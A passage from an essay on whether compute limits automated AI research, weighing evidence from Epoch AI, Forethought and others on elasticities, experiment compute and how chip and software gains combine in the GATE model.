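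Those who expect compute to limit software research can point to how AI companies use their chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs, and similar estimates for Chinese companies. Greenblatt, in his review for Epoch AI, also thought that AI companies use more compute for research than for training or useful inference, and noted that GATE doesn't model this split. But companies made these choices when chips were available and researchers were scarce, so the figures don't show how they would work if researchers were nearly free.

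A second argument is historical. Epoch AI notes that hardware and software have improved at similarly rapid rates, possibly because better hardware lets researchers explore more complex ideas. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a 2025 study in which algorithms improved 2.5-fold a year at the scale of the largest training runs but only 1.5-fold a year at small scale. If much of the gain appears only in large runs, researchers can't find it with small experiments. However, hardware and software could have improved together because of a shared cause, such as growing investment, without either depending on the other.

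Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* argues that software improvements could make AI far more capable on existing hardware, though skeptics concentrate on chips. In interviews for AI 2027, researchers estimated that with a tenth of the compute they would progress only 40% more slowly. AI researchers could also run smaller experiments, choose them better and waste less compute on bugs. Lifland adds that a company with abundant AI labor could shift toward research that needs fewer experiments.

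The interview answer doesn't settle how far extra labor could raise research effort. With an elasticity of 0.5, it would imply that compute makes up only about 7% of the initial mix of inputs, so unlimited labor could still raise research effort by about 13.5 times. With an elasticity of 1, there would be no limit. The researchers described a modest change from their current work, while the forecast involves a 900-fold increase in labor, which nobody has experienced.

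The direct statistical evidence is also weak. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate the elasticity from changes in the relative prices of labor and compute, but Cunningham and colleagues describe the findings as inconclusive. In their 2026 review, they ask AI companies to publish their spending on experiments, because the existing data can't show how much compute limits automated research. Forethought reports that Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that a feedback loop in software alone would last for more than one order of magnitude of progress. In its own median case, Forethought expects progress to start slowing near that point but to continue for several more orders of magnitude.

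### When chips matter more

If software experiments need compute, better chips speed up software progress too. Suppose compute accounts for half of research effort and the spending exponent is 0.4. Chips ten times as efficient would then raise the growth rate of software by 58% for the same budget. A model like GATE, in which software research depends only on money, would attribute all of that progress to software.

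Chips also matter more when the software ceiling is low. With constant research budgets and a software ceiling of 50, chips catch up with software after about 14 years, instead of 32 at the default ceiling. Software may run into limits unevenly, because AI may be good at improving only some parts of training. Cunningham and colleagues give an example in which two necessary steps use equal amounts of compute and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that step came to need no compute, the total would fall only by half. They also warn that AI could become much better at tasks whose results are easy to check, such as optimizing code, without becoming much better at most other work. Software efficiency would then rise faster than the share of tasks that AI can do, and simply multiplying hardware by software would overstate software's effect on the automation date.

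The training requirement determines how much of the growth in training runs can come from software before it reaches its ceiling. At GATE's default requirement, the largest run has to grow by 8.3 orders of magnitude, and software can supply at most four. At the highest requirement, $10^{41}$, the run has to grow by 12.8 orders of magnitude, so software can supply less than a third and chips and spending have to supply the rest. A higher requirement also delays the date, which gives chips more time to improve.
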